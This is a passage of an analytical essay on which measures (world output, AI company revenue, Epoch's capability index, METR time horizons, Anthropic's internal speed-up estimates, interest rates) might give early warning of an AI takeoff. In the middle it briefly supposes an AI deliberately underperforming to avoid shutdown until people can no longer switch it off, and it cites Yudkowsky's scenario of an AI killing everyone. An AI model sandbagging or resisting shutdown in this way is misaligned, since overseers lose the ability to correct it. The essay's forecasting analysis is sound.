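Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already clear by then that the West would dominate the world, and that other peoples could do little to prevent it. But world output still seemed to be on its old trend.

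He imagines an observer with modern estimates of world output, which grew as follows.

| Period | Yearly growth of world output |
|---|---|
| 1300–1350 | 0.47% |
| 1350–1400 | 0.21% |
| 1400–1500 | 0.27% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.27% |
| 1600–1650 | 0.12% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.40% |

Kokotajlo discounts the high figure for 1300–1350 as recovery from earlier disasters. He thinks the observer would first suspect a new, faster growth mode in about 1700, after the point of no return. This observer is better informed than anyone alive at the time, since even a century later the leading economists expected growth to end.

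Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary well before 1700, particularly in Europe. He trusts national population figures more than estimates of world output, and they show Britain's population growing by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Even 0.14% is very fast for the distant past. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are nearer fifty-fold. Kokotajlo answered that the world had grown faster than 0.14% in several earlier centuries, so an observer could have dismissed the British figures as noise or catch-up.

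Christiano then gave a modern version of the example, in which US output doubles in 15 years and then in seven. The observer suspects a new growth mode only at the end of the seven-year doubling, although strange things have been happening for some time. Christiano said this would not surprise him, so he and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it had seemed. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported the idea of a gap between growth and the point of no return less strongly than he had thought.

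A modern observer should also do better than the imaginary one. A seven-year doubling means growth of about 10% a year, and a CUSUM test set to the noise used above would flag that within a year or two. Kokotajlo would reply that after a pandemic or a financial crisis, respectable economists could attribute several years of such growth to recovery.

The conquest of Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument better than the date of 1700 does. No output figures, however good, would have helped the Aztecs see the danger in 1519, because it came from a small force whose home economy was growing slowly by modern standards. Such analogies show that power can shift before output does, but they don't show how often this happens, and Kokotajlo cautions against relying heavily on them.

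### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

Yudkowsky expects no useful warning from economic output. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, without ever reaching 3,000%, until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

He accepts that every powerful AI will have weaker predecessors, but not that these predecessors must have a large effect on the economy. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, they had a reactor that could almost sustain one, but it was almost useless as a source of power. Bitcoin had no predecessor with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

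He expects a similar threshold when AI becomes able to improve itself. In a nuclear reactor, each round of fission releases neutrons that cause the next round. If each round is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 rounds. If the factor is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny improvement in the design can therefore turn a reaction that would die out into one that explodes.

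Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, so its abilities would at first double in about a year rather than ten seconds. Even in his account, progress could soon become much faster. In one illustration, AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only twelve months.

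*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, shows how progress can be steady by one measure and sudden by another. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Economists who later plotted the right measure would see the same rate of progress in both years.

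Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. The summary estimates that the seven million years separating modern humans from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees are about as large a share of the history of animals as one year is of the history of AI. Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, while companies select AI systems for usefulness and would quickly take any simple change that made them much more useful. This objection seems right, and it leaves the analogy weak. Such simple changes may still exist, but companies have good reason to find them early.

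Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and found one possibility. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if this growth clearly came from widespread AI rather than recovery from a pandemic, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano acknowledged that such growth might come too late to help.

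Growth could also speed up while there is still time to act and not change the outcome. Yudkowsky imagined that a fairly crude AI might persuade voters to allow free migration and more housing, and so double world output in four years. He thought a more dangerous AI could still arrive afterwards and kill everyone. He also doubted that governments would make good use of a warning, given how slowly they had expanded vaccine production during the Covid pandemic.

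### How output figures could miss the change

Even if AI improves gradually, output could give a late warning because new technology takes time to spread. Suppose the AI in use is three years behind the best that exists, and what the best AI could produce triples every year. When the AI in use produces 1% as much as people do, the newest systems could already produce 27% as much if companies put them to work. If the danger depends on the newest systems, the delay shortens the warning by three years. Kokotajlo describes a case in which growth goes from 3% to 300% without ever stopping at 30%, because by the time companies finish installing the earlier inventions, far more powerful AI already exists.

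Regulation could lengthen the delay. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, which scientists can now design in a day but cannot sell until after years of testing and approval. He expects an AI company to be able to build a true self-driving car before the catastrophe, but to still be a few years from approval when the catastrophe comes. Christiano thinks regulation would not hide AI's effect altogether, because too many products would escape it. He lists factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and doubts that every country would forbid building them.

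An AI could also hide its abilities. If it expected people to switch it off once they learned how capable it was, it might deliberately do worse work until they could no longer do so. Output would then grow more slowly than the technology allowed during the period when a warning mattered most.

Prices can also hide progress, because economists measure real output by how much of a basket of goods people can buy. Suppose a basket costs $100, with $50 spent on goods that AI can make and $50 on goods that it can't, and people want the two in fixed proportions.

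| Fall in the cost of the first half | New price of the basket | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $55 | 82% |
| 10,000-fold | $50.005 | 100% |

The second case involves a thousand times more progress in the goods AI can make, but output ends up only 10% higher than in the first. That figure is a fair measure of living standards, since people still need the other half of the basket, but a very poor measure of what the machines can do.

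For these reasons, weak growth is poor evidence that AI is advancing slowly or will advance suddenly. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that if AI has little economic effect, people should put more weight on a gradual takeoff without economic consequences, not on an abrupt one. Tom Davidson's measure in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* avoids some of the difficulty by counting the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone has adopted it. If human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. He describes these numbers as unstable.

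### Disagreements about history and about AI

Some of these disagreements are about the past. Archaeologists could in principle find out whether farming brought a sudden jump in growth, and historians could settle whether Europe's growth was already unusual in 1500. The answers would help in choosing between Hanson's separate modes and Christiano's continuous acceleration. They would hardly affect Yudkowsky's argument, because he could accept every figure in Christiano's favour and still expect AI to cross a threshold that steam engines never crossed.

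The other disagreements are about how fast AI output will grow compared with the rest of the economy, how far AI will complement human work, and whether it can take control before it is cheap enough to replace most workers. Christiano suggested in 2023 that AI revenue could already provide some evidence. He expected revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff think it could happen at almost any lower level, so he spread their prediction evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, a third of that range is ruled out, and the odds of a slow takeoff rise by a factor of 1.5. If it reaches $100 billion, two thirds is ruled out, and the odds are three times what they were originally.

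Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about what weaker AI would earn. He argued that nobody should have expected revenue to stop below $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry that software could obviously enter. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff does require weaker AI not to have transformed the world already, so high enough revenue must count against it. He seems right, though his even spread makes the first few billions look more informative than they are. The same revenue can also support either side, because a large total suggests that weaker AI can matter economically, while very fast growth in that total makes the economy more likely to fail the doubling test.

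World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so neither side's view has been tested directly. Since OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, part of the argument has been about how soon superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will arrive. One commenter expects it within a few years and argues that this leaves too little time for weaker systems to spread and double output first.

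Others still expect some intermediate stage. In 2025 a commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argued that Christiano's main points also apply to a future kind of AI quite unlike today's language models. The commenter expects someone with a much larger computer cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip. People outside the company that trained the system would be warned only if they could find out what was happening inside it, because a year of faster research might not raise world output at all.

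## What to measure before output moves

In Hanson's model, a new growth mode grows at its later speed long before it affects the whole economy, so someone who could identify it would have much more warning than someone watching output. Hanson therefore looked back for things that were doubling every 6 to 15 years, the range his two fits give for industry, while the world economy was still growing slowly.

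Hanson's main example is scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. At those rates, the number of journals grew tenfold by 1800, while the world economy grew by about 40%. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of US engineers every 10. Hanson thinks this suggests, "though only weakly", that industrial growth came from a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists.

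Nobody could have used this signal in 1800. Hanson knew which growth rate to look for because he had already fitted it, and his counts come from a book published in 1963. Someone searching in 1800 would also have found other candidates, such as cotton imports, which grew faster than the number of journals. Hanson accepts that many things grow much faster than the economy but "almost always slow down" as its size begins to limit them. A fast-growing sector is a good place to look for an acceleration, but its growth alone is weak evidence of one.

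### The revenue of AI companies

AI companies are the obvious candidate today. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading ones, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Todd attributes much of this rise to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. The invented figures below show the effect.

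| Year | Company A, growing 3.5-fold | Company B, growing 10-fold | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | |
| 2 | 350 | 100 | 4.1-fold |
| 3 | 1,225 | 1,000 | 4.9-fold |
| 4 | 4,288 | 10,000 | 6.4-fold |

This is a very small-scale example of how Hanson's modes combine. As Todd says, continued acceleration in total AI revenue depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger company. Hanson's caveat is a reason to doubt that it can.

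AI companies' revenue would give some warning, though perhaps not much. Suppose these companies earn 0.1% of world output and all their revenue counts as extra output. If revenue triples every year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Only the third figure would stand out from ordinary variation, so revenue would give about two years' warning. If revenue instead grows eightfold every year, it adds 0.7 points in the first year and 5.6 in the second, and the warning is about a year.

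Eightfold annual growth means doubling every four months. If AI revenue were Hanson's next growth mode, his formula could be used to estimate the time from half a percentage point of extra growth to an economy that doubles annually. That would take about 27 years if the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, 2.6 years if the new sector simply added to the old, and 13 months if the transition were as sharp as the one to farming. Knowing how fast the new sector grows therefore removes only part of the uncertainty about warning time.

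### A test on invented benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for AI models, can show progress earlier than revenue, which rises only when customers buy. But the best models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, so no single one covers many years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join many benchmarks into one long series. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their model gives each AI a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*:

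expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α measures how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The fit makes it possible to compare the capabilities of two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other AI models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

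They also tested whether this method could detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress, using artificial data in which they knew the answer.

1. They made capabilities rise along a straight line that becomes steeper on a chosen date, and benchmark difficulties rise along a line that doesn't.
2. They used the two lines to generate benchmark scores, and added noise.
3. They estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, as they would with real data.
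4. They fitted two joined straight lines to the best models' capabilities, letting the computer choose the date of the break.
5. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

In their main example, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress about three months after it began. They then varied the conditions.

| Change to the simulation | Result |
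|---|---|
| Noise rises from half to four times the normal level | Detection takes 4.1 times as long on average |
| All models speed up, instead of a quarter of them | Detection is 27% faster |
| Progress speeds up 4-fold or 8-fold instead of 2-fold | Little difference |
| Progress does not speed up at all | False alarm in 38% of cases on average, from 14% to 54% |

Noise lengthens the delay about as much as theory predicts. After a speed-up, the gap between capability and its old trend widens steadily, so the accumulated evidence grows with the cube of time, and eight times the noise should make the delay four times as long. By the same reasoning, moving from a twofold to a fourfold speed-up should halve the delay, but in the simulation it hardly changed the delay, probably because the method needs a few new leading models after the break, however good they are.

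The false alarms are a serious weakness. Suppose one in ten of the periods someone tests contains a real speed-up, and the method catches all of them. Only about 23% of alarms would be correct with a false-alarm rate of 38%, and about 44% with a rate of 14%, the best case in the simulations. Letting the computer choose the break date probably adds to the false alarms, because chance alone will often make some stretch of the data look steeper. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc, and recommend it for flagging possible speed-ups that people should check against other evidence. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration may be gradual, while the test looks for a single break.

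### How long the 2024 speed-up went unreported

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real benchmark scores, it placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and by 0.69 after it, 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of their twofold threshold, so by their rule they had not detected a speed-up.

The result appeared on 28 November 2025, nearly 20 months after the break. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with its public Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same measure. Before 8 April 2024, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year; afterwards, it rose by 15.5. The 90% range for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which puts the delay in publication at 15 to 32 months.

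The delay was much longer than the simulated three months mainly because nobody was using the method in 2024. Even if someone had been, three months might not have been enough. Over the four years Epoch analysed, only 17 models set a new record, roughly one every three months, so an observer in July 2024 would have had about one new data point.

Even with data to the end of 2025, the evidence for the break was moderate. The data were 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one (the Bayes factor), which should have raised a 20% belief in a break to about 59%. A CUSUM test that allows one false alarm a century signals a break only when the data are about 100 times as probable with one as without.

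Epoch AI had compared the break only with a single straight line. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by how well each predicted later scores. Progress had sped up on three of the four. A separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, described the data best. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the shape of the acceleration is unclear from the data.

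Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, had not sped up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. The three measures where progress did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks. Computers can check the answers to such tasks, and companies can train models on them directly. Progress may therefore have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

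Another objection is that the points on the index may not be equal in size. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If a point near the top of the index represents a smaller real gain than one lower down, the same progress will look faster as models improve. This is hard to rule out, but it matters less because a measure in natural units, such as hours of work, sped up at the same time.

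The index rose steadily for two years after reasoning models appeared, at a rate Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends from published data, gives a score of 174 for the best model in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a rise of 14 points a year would have brought the index to about 167. The new score is 6 or 7 points higher. Epoch's margin of error for a single leading model can span about 7 points, so the difference could be noise. It could also be a one-off jump or the start of a steeper rise.

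### Tasks that became too short

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress in hours of human work. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which an AI has a 50% success rate. They call this length the AI's time horizon.

METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 40% speed-up in METR's series to October 2024. METR's report therefore came about five months after progress sped up on this measure, and eleven months after Epoch's break of April 2024. METR pointed to faster progress much sooner than Epoch did, though only as a possibility.

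| Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| From 2024, as METR saw it in March 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 2024 and 2025, in *METR Time Horizons* | 3.5 months | 11-fold |
| 2023 to April 2026, in Globaia's chart of METR's data | 129 days | 7-fold |

The rate depends heavily on the starting year. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 onwards but 131 days from 2023. In March it corrected its statistical assumptions, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Horizons were growing so fast that a 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress.

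*METR Time Horizons* also considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 did not last. Even if growth then returned to its old pace, two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, putting AI about two years ahead of the old trend. Early on, an observer would have seen the same figures whether the acceleration was temporary or lasting.

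Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, a record when METR published it. At an 80% success rate, its time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so someone tracking reliable work would have seen little progress.

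The upper end of METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too few long tasks. By April 2026 the longest time horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At the recent rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to about 110 in a year, which is nearly three weeks of full-time work. Measuring that would require writing tasks of that length and timing people on them. For now, a further acceleration could go unnoticed on this measure.

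### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI does much of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up further without any change in the economy. Measuring how much of that work AI does would come closest to providing the warning that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about, but AI companies hold almost all the evidence.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress as a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's September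 technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Some of the estimates below measure Anthropic's overall pace, and others measure how much AI contributes to that pace.

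| Estimate | Who made it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Private August report, one leading indicator | METR, from Anthropic's figures | 1.97-fold |
| Technical report on Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | At least 1.5-fold |
| Technical report on Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 1.7-fold |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | METR | 1.9-fold (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend with other companies' models added | METR | 1.4-fold |
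| Overall judgement for October 2026 | METR | About 2-fold (1.3 to 3) |

The benchmark estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, did not cause the faster rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

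Outsiders could hardly have found this in public data. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi notes that with the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with no change in the rate. The index METR used had been rising faster for about thirteen months when METR published its results, and Anthropic knew sooner. The lag between Anthropic and outsiders is separate from the statistical delay, and shortening it would require more access rather than better methods.

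The lower figure of 1.4 is an important check because Anthropic may have been behind other companies in 2025 and then caught up, in which case its models would exaggerate the speed-up of AI as a whole. But other companies may have trained their earlier models more closely on the kinds of task in the index, which would make 1.4 too low. METR accepts that either is possible. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

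It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. That would meet the threshold if it applies to the total pace, but not if it applies only to AI's contribution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

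Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reply that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

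### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic has also published a measure much like the job-automation ratings that Hanson suggested tracking in 2019. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Globaia gives the monthly share of this work in 2026 that Claude led, meaning Claude did most of a task and a person approved the result.

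| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

None of the work was fully automated. Claude rated the work itself, which looks like a conflict of interest, but its ratings exactly matched those of staff 59% of the time, while two staff members matched each other only 35% of the time. The larger problem is that we can't tell how much faster research goes from whether AI leads a task. A company could hand over many routine tasks and still wait for the same few decisions and experiments.

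Code has the same limitation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its products and systems as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a standard economic formula, which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 2.8 if coding is half of the work, but by 1.5 if it is a fifth.

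Staff surveys are the weakest evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight, because people answered quickly and individuals can become more productive without the company speeding up by the same amount. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised the size and wording of a staff survey.

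METR had good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. It once had sixteen experienced programmers do their usual tasks, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts that the programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The models of that time were far weaker, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' actual and perceived speed is still a reason for caution about self-reports.

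Company data can also suggest that progress has not sped up. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading and METR's findings could both be right if progress has sped up mainly on well-specified tasks, or mainly at Anthropic.

### A jump or a loop

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain from better tools or the start of a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The loop can fade if each improvement takes more research than the last. In a July 2026 note on the economics of self-improvement, published by METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill treat the strength of this feedback as a question for economic modelling.

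The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30. In the first column, the pace stays at 30 points a year, while in the second it doubles again with every further 30 points the index gains.

| Months from now | Rise in the index after a one-off jump | Rise in the index with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 15 points | 18 points |
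| 9 | 22.5 points | 32 points |
| 12 | 30 points | 51 points |

After six months the difference is 3 points, well within the margin of error for a single model. The difference becomes clear only at about nine months, when the pace in the second case has more than doubled again.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose authors include Kokotajlo, put METR's estimate into its model in November 2026. If the present pace holds, 2027 would bring as much progress as two earlier years, or four to five with a loop. All six authors now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in its field to arrive during 2027. Globaia also reports that writers at the newsletter Scheme are sceptical and think one larger training run might explain the jump. If the true speed-up is 1.2- to 1.5-fold, they expect superintelligence around 2030.

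METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it doesn't claim to know whether one would.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations could signal an acceleration before the technology behind it has spread. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher rates. Since long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world within a few decades.

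A rough calculation shows how large the signal could be. Suppose there is a chance *p* that, before a bond matures in *T* years, its owner becomes so rich or so dead that the repayment is worth almost nothing. Investors will then pay only 1 − *p* of the usual price, which raises the yearly interest rate by about

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Chance before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
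|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These are upper limits, since even fast growth takes time to make people that rich. If investors saw a 10% chance of such a change within thirty years, the effect on rates would be easy to miss among ordinary influences such as government borrowing and central bank policy. So low rates are better evidence against a widespread belief that the change is near than against a modest chance of it.

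Interest rates can also rise without an acceleration in growth, or fail to rise before one. A boom in building data centres raises the demand for loans, and so interest rates, whether or not the investment pays off. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which would push rates down just before output growth sped up. Only a few people may gain from AI, and most savers may not expect to become richer.

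Interest rates reflect what investors believe. In Adam Smith's day the English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime, even though the Industrial Revolution was just beginning. Rates also lagged behind the rise in productivity growth in the simulation by Edge and colleagues. Markets could give decades of warning of an acceleration, but only if investors foresaw it rather than waiting for the output figures.

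The table compares the measures. The leads are rough judgements, and all assume that AI's effects on output follow its capabilities.

| Measure | Expected lead over output | Detection delay | Main cause of false alarms | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | 1 to 2 years | About a year, to compare yearly growth | A changing mix of companies; sectors that later slow down | Growing 8-fold a year in early 2026 |
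| Epoch's Capabilities Index | Unknown; years if companies adopt AI slowly | 3 months in simulation, 15 to 32 months for the 2024 speed-up | Noise between models; training aimed at what benchmarks test | 174 in November 2026, about 6 points above trend |
| METR's time horizons | Unknown; years if companies adopt AI slowly | 5 to 11 months for the 2024 speed-up | Too few long tasks | About 17 hours in April 2026, beyond the reliable range |
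| Anthropic's pace of progress | Probably longer than for public benchmarks | About 13 months for outsiders | Catching up with rivals; a one-off jump | About 2-fold in October 2026 (1.3 to 3) |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads | Probably longer than for public benchmarks | Weeks, once the company publishes | Handing over routine tasks without faster research | 26% in August 2026 |
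| Long-term real interest rates | Decades if investors foresee the change, otherwise none | Unknown | Government borrowing; investment booms | Too low in 2023 to suggest that investors expected a transformation soon |
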